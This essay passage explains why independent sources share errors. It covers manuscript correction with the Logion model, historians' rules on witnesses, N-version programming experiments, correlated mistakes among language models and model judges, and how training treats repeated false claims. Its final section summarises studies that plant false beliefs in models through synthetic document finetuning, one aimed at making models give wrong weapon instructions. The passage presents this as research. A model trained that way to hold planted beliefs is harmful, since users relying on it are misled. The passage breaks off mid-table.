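The researchers then compared several detectors, none of which they had trained on Psellos. They used the same kind of ranking score as Gorbett and colleagues, where guessing gets 50%. The best detector, a model trained to tell original words from plausible replacements, scored 75% on digitisation errors, 71% on print errors and 59% on scribal errors. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 52% on scribal errors. The test was unusually hard because the first model had already rated most of the correct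 words as suspicious. The scribal labels are less certain than the others because the expert could check a digital text against the book, but had no original by Psellos to check the scribes' copies against.

One of the 61 scribal errors shows how the expert reasoned. A manuscript has the article *to* where the verb requires *tou*, and a letter by Psellos has the verb with the expected form. The expert then noticed that the line above has *tou* where it should have *to*, so the scribe had probably confused the two.

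Most of Logion's useful flags concern errors that the manuscripts do not share. In Battezzato and colleagues' volume, Yuecheng Li and Johannes Haubold went through the top 500 flags in one report. They accepted both the flag and the correction in 91 cases and rejected 278 flags outright. The rest were uncertain, merely plausible, badly corrected or caused by stray marks in the data. The 91 good corrections dealt with these kinds of error:

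| Origin of the error | Number |
|---|---|
| Modern editor misread the manuscripts | 32 |
| Scribe | 23 |
| Digitisation | 20 |
| Misprint in the edition | 10 |
| Modern editor chose a bad reading | 6 |

Of the first 50 flags, 34 were good corrections, but only two of those concerned scribal errors. Logion's highest-confidence flags were for words that do not exist in Greek, which scribes seldom wrote.

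A modern misreading can appear to have independent support. Logion twice flagged *philatē*, "dearest", in a poem by Psellos and proposed the normal form, *philtatē*. An online dictionary listed *philatē* as a rare Byzantine word. But two of the three manuscripts have *philtatē*, and the project could not check the third. The dictionary entry was based on these two passages and one other, which was also an error.

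Logion's most impressive find is an apparent error that the manuscripts share. In another poem, the speaker is beaten in a crowded church and struggles to get away, "wailing at home" (*oikoi*) in the manuscripts. Logion suggested *oimoi*, "alas", instead. The speaker is not at home yet, "alas" suits the poem's mock-tragic style, and the Greek letters for *k* and *m* look alike in some handwriting. Graziosi, who discusses the case in the volume, finds the correction convincing. No known manuscript confirms it, and the model could not produce reasons for it.

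The method can work because the mistake is in every copy of one poem but not in other Greek texts. Cowen-Breen and colleagues trained their model on about 70 million words, so an error in one line barely affects what it learns from the rest. If scribes had made the same change in every text, the model would have learned the changed form as normal Greek. The incorrect count of 48 human chromosomes was repeated across texts in this way.

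Scribes who simplified a text also made their changes harder to find because, as Cowen-Breen and colleagues point out, the altered version can be more probable than what the author wrote. Many of the Logion suggestions that Li and Haubold rejected would have simplified the text further. Logion wrongly flagged a verb in the future tense eleven times, usually proposing the more common present. It also tended to replace the dative case, which was becoming rarer in Psellos's time. An editor who accepted these suggestions would have introduced the kind of error that Logion is supposed to remove.

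### Independent witnesses

Historians want to know what happened as well as what an author wrote, so they have to ask whether their sources learned of an event independently. Ernst Bernheim's *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode* (1889) and Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos's *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898) taught generations of students to count sources that copied each other as one. People who watch the same event notice different details and choose different words, so accounts that match too closely probably have a common origin. Langlois and Seignobos concluded that agreement on a few points between otherwise different accounts is stronger evidence than agreement on everything.

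The philosopher Aviezer Tucker gave these rules a Bayesian form in *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004). When sources resemble each other, historians first ask whether a common cause explains the resemblance better than separate causes. If it does, the common cause might be the event itself, which the sources learned about independently, or an earlier account they all used. If they learned about the event independently, their agreement on an unlikely detail is especially strong evidence, because two witnesses probably wouldn't invent the same one.

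Witnesses who never copied each other can still share an assumption. Langlois and Seignobos remarked that there is far better testimony for the devil than for Pisistratus, a ruler of ancient Athens. Thousands of people declared that they had seen the devil, but no eyewitness account of Pisistratus survives. Counting independent witnesses would lead historians to accept the devil and reject Pisistratus. They do the opposite because they judge testimony partly by what they know about nature.

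### The Donation of Constantine

In a document called the Donation of Constantine, the Roman emperor Constantine, who died in 337, grants Pope Sylvester authority over Rome and the western empire. An unknown author forged it, probably in the eighth century. Some people doubted it early on, but most medieval readers accepted it. Even Dante, who argued that Constantine had no right to give away the empire, believed he had done so.

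In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla, who worked for a king in conflict with the pope, showed that the Donation of Constantine was a forgery. Much of his evidence came from its Latin. It has the emperor consult his "satraps", a title for Persian governors that Roman government did not use. It describes a diadem as a crown of gold and jewels, but in Constantine's time the word meant a band of cloth. It also ranks Constantinople among the great seats of the Church, although the city did not yet exist under that name.

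Valla compared the Donation's language with other Latin texts, much as Logion compares one line with the rest of Greek, so he needed neither another copy nor a new find. This worked because the forger had written in the Latin of his own time. A better imitation might have escaped detection. The comparison also could not rule out that Constantine had made a similar gift in some lost document. To argue against that possibility, Valla relied on neglected historical sources, which describe later emperors ruling Italy and never mention such a transfer. Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman, had pointed out the same omission a few years earlier.

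### The medieval flat earth

Many nineteenth-century historians believed that medieval scholars thought the earth was flat. Washington Irving's 1828 biography of Columbus shows him defending a round earth against churchmen in Salamanca. John William Draper (1874) and Andrew Dickson White (1896) presented this supposed medieval belief as part of a long war between science and religion, and textbooks repeated the claim well into the twentieth century.

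Two early Christian writers, Lactantius and Cosmas Indicopleustes, rejected a round earth, and historians treated them as representative of the whole period. But Cosmas wrote in Greek, and nobody published a Latin translation until the eighteenth century. Thomas Aquinas mentioned the round earth at the start of his *Summa Theologiae* as an example of a fact that two sciences can prove in different ways. Columbus's critics objected that Asia was too far away to reach by sailing west, and they were right, because he had badly underestimated the size of the globe.

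Several historians corrected the story in the first half of the twentieth century, using sources that their predecessors had neglected. Medieval students had learned astronomy from Sacrobosco's *On the Sphere*, which argues that the earth is round, and printed copies had been available since 1472. Jeffrey Burton Russell's *Inventing the Flat Earth* (1991) traces the story's origins.

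## Common failures in independently built programs and models

The historians who repeated the flat-earth story had read one another's books, but programmers who never see each other's code can make the same mistakes, and so can language models from different companies. Engineers have studied this problem for decades because they rely on duplicate parts to keep aircraft and power stations safe.

### Redundancy and the beta factor

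A *common-mode failure* occurs when several redundant components fail on the same occasion for the same reason. An aircraft may carry three copies of a part so that the others can take over if one breaks. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of such a system.

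Reliability engineers often estimate this risk with the *beta-factor model*. Suppose each component fails with probability $q$. The model assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of a component's failures have a cause that disables every component at once, and that the rest are independent. Two redundant components then both fail with a probability of about

$$\beta q + (1-\beta)^2q^2.$$

If $q$ is 0.001 and $\beta$ is 0.1, this is about 0.000101, roughly a hundred times the one in a million that full independence would give. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. Adding more components would shrink only the second term, so the total would stay near $\beta q$, or one in 10,000.

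Engineers can estimate $\beta$ for pumps or valves from records of past breakdowns. A new program has no such record, and some builders of redundant software assumed that its versions would fail independently.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. When Knight and Leveson wrote, two different programs controlled the wing slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

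Some supporters also proposed simplifying testing by running two versions on many inputs and accepting the outputs whenever they matched, which would avoid having to work out the right answers. This method, called cross-checking, misses every case in which both versions give the same wrong output.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each of 27 students wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The decision depends on fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The students could consult textbooks but not each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each program got a different set of tests so that the screening would not remove the same faults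 from all of them.

The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 true-or-false results differed from those of a 28th program, which they called the gold program. Individually, the 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs.

To see how often independent programs would fail together, let $p_i$ be the failure rate of program $i$. The probabilities that no program fails on an input and that exactly one fails are

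$$P_0=\prod_i(1-p_i), \qquad P_1=\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j),$$

so two or more fail with probability $P = 1-P_0-P_1$. With the observed failure rates, that comes to about 126 inputs in a million. In fact, two or more programs failed on 1,255. Knight and Leveson measured the excess in standard deviations, with $K = 1{,}255$ and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$:

$$z=\frac{K-nP}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}}=100.51.$$

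A test statistic above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. At least three programs failed together on 704 of the 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so habits picked up at one university do not explain the shared failures.

Knight and Leveson describe two of these faults. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This would be harmless with exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and rounding can change the result in borderline cases. The other fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, then seen from one of the points, the other two are either in the same direction, at an angle of 0 degrees, or in opposite directions, at 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the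 second case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The cosine fault, by contrast, made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times, even though four programs shared it.

Knight and Leveson admitted that all 28 programs, including the gold program, might contain the same undetected fault, though they thought it very unlikely. They correctly pointed out that such a fault would only strengthen their conclusion, but no comparison in the experiment could have revealed it.

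*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to protect a nuclear reactor. The final versions seemed perfect. Researchers later repeated the debugging in a different way, compared the results with the original programs, and found a fault they shared, which came from an incorrect acceptance test.

### The dispute over the experiment

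Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested casual student programming instead of a rigorous method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much variety. They also had a contrary result from their own experiment, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six programming languages and only two pairs of identical faults appeared among the 93 found.

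In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because voting fails when programs fail on the same input, whether or not their faults look alike. The rival experiment had not reported how often that happened. Its 64-page specification also dictated the algorithms, so the six programs had nearly the same design. Knight and Leveson's specification was short because they had removed such instructions to leave room for variety. In their experiment, one participant who had programmed professionally for more than ten years had faults that coincided with those of a student who had never done so.

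The most persuasive part of the reply describes a repeat of the experiment by a NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics. The group collected 20 programs written with a method close to the one the critics recommended, and it too found that the failures were not independent.

The critics were right that better methods help. Bishop reports that in the NASA experiment, the average group of three programs failed only about four times less often than a single program. In a later flight-control experiment with clearer specifications and tougher acceptance tests, it failed about 13 times less often. He attributes most of the improvement to programs with fewer faults. If most versions have no faults, two correct ones can outvote the third, and it hardly matters whether faults are independent.

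Experiments like these can only show dependence in programs that fail fairly often. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example with three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they are independent, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If the true rate were once in 100,000 hours, more than 300 times as high, a year of testing would still probably produce no joint failure, and engineers might conclude that the versions were independent. For systems that must almost never fail, the test would have to run for centuries or longer.

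### Why separate work produces joint failures

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee published a model in which programs fail together even though their authors have no influence on each other. Imagine all the programs that teams might write from one specification. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them that fail on input $x$, which we can call the difficulty of $x$. If we pick two programs at random, both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

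$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta),$$

where the last step is just the definition of variance. The squared average is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Separate teams therefore produce more joint failures than independence predicts whenever some inputs are harder than others.

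Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and 10% of programs fail on each of them, while no program fails on the rest. A typical program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on one input in a million. The true rate is $0.01 \times 0.1^2$, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as high. Learning that one program has failed on an input raises the chance that another fails on it from 0.1% to 10%, because the first failure shows that the input is hard.

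In this example, a majority vote of three programs fails about 3.6 times less often than a single program. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail more than 300 times less often. Adding programs would still help, because most programs get even the hard inputs right. But when more than half of all programs get an input wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. An input that every program gets wrong has a difficulty of 1, and no number of programs can outvote that error.

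The same input can make several programs fail even when their programmers made different mistakes. Knight and Leveson were puzzled to find that many of the joint failures they observed came from faults in unrelated parts of the programs. The programs failed together because the same input sent each one down a path that contained a fault.

Bishop describes one way this can happen, called error masking. Suppose a program outputs "true" if any of several conditions is true. A mistake about one condition then changes the output only when all the others are false. If the others are all false for 5% of inputs, and two programs make independent mistakes about that condition at rate $p$, each program visibly fails at rate $0.05p$. Both visibly fail at rate $0.05p^2$, which is 20 times the $0.0025p^2$ expected if the visible failures were independent. The missile specification joins many conditions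 this way, so Bishop suggests that it may be close to a worst case. The excess of joint failures that Knight and Leveson measured may therefore be larger than in other software.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. If programs written with method A have difficulty $\theta_A$ and those written with method B have difficulty $\theta_B$, then

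$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If 10% of A's programs fail on one set of inputs and 10% of B's fail on another set that doesn't overlap with it, a program from A and a program from B will never fail on the same input, which is better than independence. Bishop reports that one of the reactor programs had a fault that could only produce a wrong 1 and another had a fault that could only produce a wrong 0, so the two were never wrong at the same time.

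Forcing teams to work differently helps only if it changes which inputs they find hard. In the experiments Bishop reviewed, the choice of programming language had little effect on common faults. Different methods also cannot help if the specification is wrong, since every team will then implement the same error.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Writing many versions of a program used to be expensive, but a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it write, run and revise code, can produce one cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. The researchers then ran these 48 programs on a million inputs and compared the results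 with those of their own reference program.

| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number predicted by independence | about 126 | about 115 |
| Excess in standard deviations ($z$) | 100.51 | 29.20 |

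The agents' programs were better overall but still failed together almost four times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Using different agent systems did not prevent this. In 158 pairs of programs from different systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the faults involved two conditions that check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through them has a radius of 13. A program with this fault will incorrectly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

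Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups. About 68% of the groups never failed. The other 5,452 failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. Voting had removed the faults that only one or two programs had, including those of the worst program, but left a fault that many programs shared.

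The experiment used a single specification, in print since 1986, so the models may have seen it or discussions of it during training. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, instead used 224 programming contest problems. They had twelve models write solutions in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They left out problems for which nearly all or hardly any earlier solutions were correct.

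A majority vote of five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. The researchers estimated that this was only 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five solutions came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Combining different models helped much more than changing the language or the prompt. But even the strongest pair of models was less reliable (0.97) than the best model alone (0.98).

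The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty solutions. For one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same basic mistake. They used only totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. Different failure patterns can therefore make programs' underlying mistakes look more independent than they are.

### When models give the same wrong answer

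*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using two sets of multiple-choice results. In the first set, which covered 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, which covered 349 models and usually had ten options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

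Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are as tempting as Philadelphia was in the question about Pennsylvania's capital. But Kim and colleagues also found that some pairs of models agreed far more than others. Models from the same company were more likely to agree, as were models with the same basic architecture or a similar size.

More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. On the set with 71 models, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had an agreement rate about 13 percentage points higher than two average ones. Coming from the same company added only about two points. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement, because the method counts a shared error when the key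 is wrong and two good models both give the right answer.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The two results do not directly conflict, because Kim and colleagues checked whether two wrong answers matched, while Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same tests. The tasks and models also differed, so it is unclear whether stronger models generally share more of their errors.

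Agreement on wrong answers distorts the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used strong models' answers as the answer key and found that this inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge. If the judge and the model make the same mistake, the judge marks it as correct. A model more accurate than the judge scores too low because it loses marks for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong.

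### Panels and votes

Using several judges should reduce this problem if their errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The formula for the effective number of sources gave 2.18 for the nine judges.

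All nine judges were right on 290 sentence pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. With independent errors, fewer than one such shared failure would be expected. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Kohli sorted the pairs by how much the human annotators had disagreed, but this measure of difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall.

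In this test, an error means a disagreement with most annotators, and reasonable people can disagree about many of the sentences. On the pairs that every judge missed, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", which was the right answer for only 16.5% of all pairs. The models may have used a broader definition of contradiction than the annotators. That would be a different kind of shared error from a false belief about the world.

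Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, used questions with firmer answers. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, each with four options and one correct answer according to experts. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The table compares their majority vote with Kohli's results on three sets of questions:

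| Task | Models voting | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences, first set | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Relation between sentences, second set | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Better of two explanations | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

Shared errors only partly explain why the vote did worse than the best model. The models in the Colombian test ranged in accuracy from 58% to 90.5%, and each had one vote, so weak models could outvote strong ones. The vote was still about ten points more accurate than the average model. Voting also doesn't require knowing any correct answers, but identifying the best model does.

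At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer but that voting cannot recover it. The figure is weak support for that conclusion, because at least one of 15 people guessing independently among four options would be right on 98.7% of questions.

Every model missed five of the questions, but not always because of a shared false belief. One question required a government resolution that the researchers had not supplied, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. The correct answers to the other two were options like "both" and "none of the above", and models tended to choose more specific options. A list of questions that every model gets wrong is therefore useful for finding bad questions as well as shared errors.

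In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. Five small open models, each with two styles of prompt, served as ten judges but were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with about 0.2 for the open models.

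The leading models' errors were more highly correlated, but these models shared fewer errors in total because they were more accurate. Two judges with an accuracy of about 92% and a correlation of 0.56 are both wrong on roughly 5% of the items. For the open models with one style of prompt, which had an accuracy of 66% and a correlation of 0.20, the figure is about 16%. However, when a leading model did make an error, another leading model was less likely to catch it.

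Combining leading and open models gave the highest effective number of judges in the comparison, about 3.8 for a panel of eleven. But that panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Adding independent judges may not improve a vote if they are often wrong.

### Errors that one model repeats and another does not

Language models pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A common way to detect errors is to ask a question repeatedly and distrust answers that vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied "self-consistent errors", in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed as common or became more common. All four types of detection method they tested did poorly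 on self-consistent errors.

Tan and colleagues also found that these errors often differ from one model to another. They used this to build a better detector, which combines the internal numbers of the answering model with those of a second model. Their result is consistent with the finding that models agree on their wrong answers, because the two concern different sets of questions.

Suppose two models answer 100 multiple-choice questions with four options, and each gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on 10 questions, and on six of those they choose the same wrong answer. By Kim and colleagues' measure, the models agree on 60% of their joint errors. But the second model repeats only six of the first model's 20 errors, because it answers 10 of those questions correctly and gives a different wrong answer on four. Six is still more than the one or two errors that independent models choosing wrong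 answers at random would share.

A second model is therefore well worth consulting. In this example, its answers would differ from the first model's on 14 of the first model's 20 errors, though this wouldn't show which model is right. Both models make the other six errors, so a third model is likely to catch a smaller share of those six than the second caught of the original 20. With enough models, the remaining errors are mostly those that nearly every model makes.

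### Whether the data or the method is at fault

Correlated errors alone cannot show that models learned their mistakes from the same text. Two models may share an error because both learned it from the same false sentences, because similar training methods led them to the same bad shortcut, or because the question is hard for anyone. Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies equally in all these cases because it includes how difficult each input is but not why. The students who wrote the missile programs had not trained on a common corpus, yet their programs failed on some of the same inputs.

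The circle fault in the coding agents' programs could have several causes. Tutorials may confuse the circle through three points with the smallest circle around them. Training may have taught the models to use a familiar formula without checking whether it fits. Or the two circles may be easy to mix up. Any of these causes would produce the same failures on the same inputs.

Comparing models from different companies does not separate these explanations, because the models differ in both data and method, and companies seldom disclose either in full. Models from different companies may also share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

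Nogueira and colleagues argue that memorised code was probably not the main cause of the failures they saw. They analysed only solutions that failed a test, and a model that had memorised a correct solution would have passed. The faults also looked like poor reasoning, such as choosing an algorithm that was too slow. This is good evidence against copying, but a model can also learn poor reasoning from its training data. If many programming guides recommend a slow algorithm, for example, a model could learn to choose it without memorising any program.

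Hossain and colleagues tested whether training on people's preferences between responses makes models' errors more alike. When they gave three open models this extra training, the average correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so the training did not by itself reproduce the strong correlation between leading models. The difficulty of the questions, as measured by the open models' errors, did not explain that correlation either. The researchers say their experiment does not identify the cause.

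A more direct test would vary the data and the method separately. Researchers could train four models, one for each combination of two corpora and two training methods. Pairs of models that share neither would show how often errors coincide because the questions are difficult. If pairs that share only a corpus made the same errors much more often than this baseline, and pairs that share only a method did not, the data would be the likely cause. To trace a particular false answer, researchers could remove or correct the sentences that assert it in one corpus and train again.

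## What training does with a false claim that documents repeat

Simple experiments with controlled training data suggest that a model can become more accurate than the documents it was trained on if they contain different mistakes, but usually not if they repeat the same one.

### How scattered errors cancel out

A model that learns to predict text learns how often each answer appears. Suppose 40% of documents answer a question correctly, and the other 60% give six different wrong answers in equal numbers. A model that gives answers at the same rates as the corpus will be right 40% of the time. But each wrong answer appears in only 10% of the documents, so a model that always gives its most probable answer will always be right.

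Developers can adjust this behaviour with a setting called *temperature*. At temperature $\tau$, a program raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower temperatures favour the most probable answer. The table gives the probability of a correct answer in this example, and in a variant where the 60% all give the same wrong answer:

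| Temperature | Six different wrong answers | The same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature works like holding a vote among the documents. It removes scattered errors but makes a common one more likely.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when a model can outperform every expert whose work it learned from. In their mathematical model, each of $k$ experts is equally likely to answer any given question. The prediction with the lowest loss is then the average of the experts' probabilities, $f_1$ to $f_k$, and its expected score $R$ is the average of their scores:

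$$R\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i\right) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

At temperature 1, therefore, the model cannot beat the best expert. At a low temperature it can, such as when the experts know different subjects. Suppose one of ten experts knows the answer to a question and the other nine guess at random among 20 options. On average, the correct answer gets 14.5% of the probability and each wrong answer gets 4.5%. A low temperature favors the most probable answer, so the model would usually answer correctly. If the other nine experts shared a misconception, the model would usually repeat it.

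Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on written records of online games by players below a certain rating. The models were not given the board, the rules or the ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removed individual players' blunders.

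A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' mistakes vary less, and they found less variety in those players' moves. But they could measure variety only in positions that came up often, and comparing three models cannot establish the cause. They also point out that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

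### When half the solutions are wrong

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours correct answers when correct and incorrect ones are equally common. He trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one. In one corpus, the incorrect solutions contained random errors. In another, they contained *coherent errors*, meaning that a single false rule produced the wrong answer to every problem of the same type.

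Researchers usually score such models by counting how often they give the correct solution a higher probability than one incorrect solution. This pairwise score exaggerates the preference for correct answers. Suppose a model gives the correct solution 50% and divides the rest equally among ten wrong solutions, because it cannot predict which error will appear. The correct solution then has a higher probability than the wrong one in every comparison, 50% to 5%, even though the model has only matched the proportion of correct solutions in the corpus.

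Krestnikov therefore counted every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced. If the model gives the correct solution a probability of $c$ and the $n$ possible wrong ones probabilities of $w_1$ to $w_n$, the correct share is

$$\frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}.$$

A model that only matches the corpus scores exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions are possible. The two methods gave very different results:

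| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise score | Random errors: correct share | Coherent errors: correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest model favoured correct solutions over random errors by only nine percentage points. On a second corpus, a model of that size gave nearly the same figure, 59.4%, and the preference already appeared at 12 million parameters. The smaller models' low shares do not show that they preferred wrong answers, because small models spread some probability over solutions that never appeared in training. This lowers the share more when the formula includes more wrong solutions.

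Coherent errors have only one wrong solution per problem, so this issue does not affect the share. It was slightly below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%, so training had given the correct rule no advantage over the false one.

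The model then favored whichever kind of solution was more common. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, it preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. Random errors were much less harmful. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution's share was 36.1%, well above the 20% expected if the model had matched the corpus.

Krestnikov also tried this on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered by the same substitutions throughout, such as "Japan" for every "France" and "Tokyo" for every "Paris". The models preferred the true paragraph in 46–49% of pairs, so again they did not favor the truth.

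### Why coherent errors survive

Krestnikov originally explained these results by compression. A model can store one correct rule compactly but must memorise random errors one by one, while a coherent false rule takes up no more room than the correct one. If this were the reason, a model should assign more probability to the correct answer as the system of errors becomes more complicated.

Two of Krestnikov's experiments seemed to confirm this, but he withdrew them as evidence for compression after adding up the probability of all the possible wrong solutions. In one, each problem used a false rule picked at random from a list. Lengthening the list from one rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, but the correct solution's share of the total probability stayed at about 48%. In the other, a single false rule added a number from a table to a product. As the table grew from one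 number to 64, the correct solution's score against the one wrong solution in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all the possible wrong solutions fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The model had not learned the larger tables, so it spread its probability over many wrong solutions.

A further experiment suggests that predictability matters more. The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, and the scoring always used the same set of possible wrong solutions. When the error was random, the correct share was 54.5–56.8%. When a single digit in the problem determined the error, so that the models could learn to predict it, the share fell to 43.1–44.7%. The data don't show whether the models shifted toward the false answers or only became less confident in the correct ones. The models still gave the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong solution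 that the digit determined.

Krestnikov could not explain one exception. The false rule with a one-number table always added the same number to the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. Although this error is coherent, the correct solution beat it at every model size, with a share of 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6% at 86 million. So some consistent false rules lose to the correct solution, but it isn't clear which.

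In these experiments, at least a fifth of the solutions were correct, and usually half were. An error that every source shares is a harder case than any Krestnikov tested. If every document that mentions the number of human chromosomes gives 48, the model has no examples of 46 to learn from, and lowering the temperature makes 48 more likely. The model could reach the correct number only through other things it had learned.

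### Claims that clash with other knowledge

Other experiments show how much a model's existing knowledge protects it from false claims. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) taught false claims to language models. They described an imaginary world in which a claim was true, and had a language model write about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They then trained another model on these documents as if they were part of its original corpus. One purpose was to make models give wrong instructions to people who want to build weapons.

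Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in many situations. By this standard, models came to believe most of the false claims in the study. For example, they believed that Saudi Arabia was one of twelve countries bidding for the 2034 football World Cup, when it was the only bidder. The claims they were least likely to believe, such as that the result of a mathematical expression depends on where you are, contradicted basic knowledge.

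Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested 24 false claims more thoroughly, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They sorted the claims by plausibility:

| Type of false claim | Example | Held up when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually |
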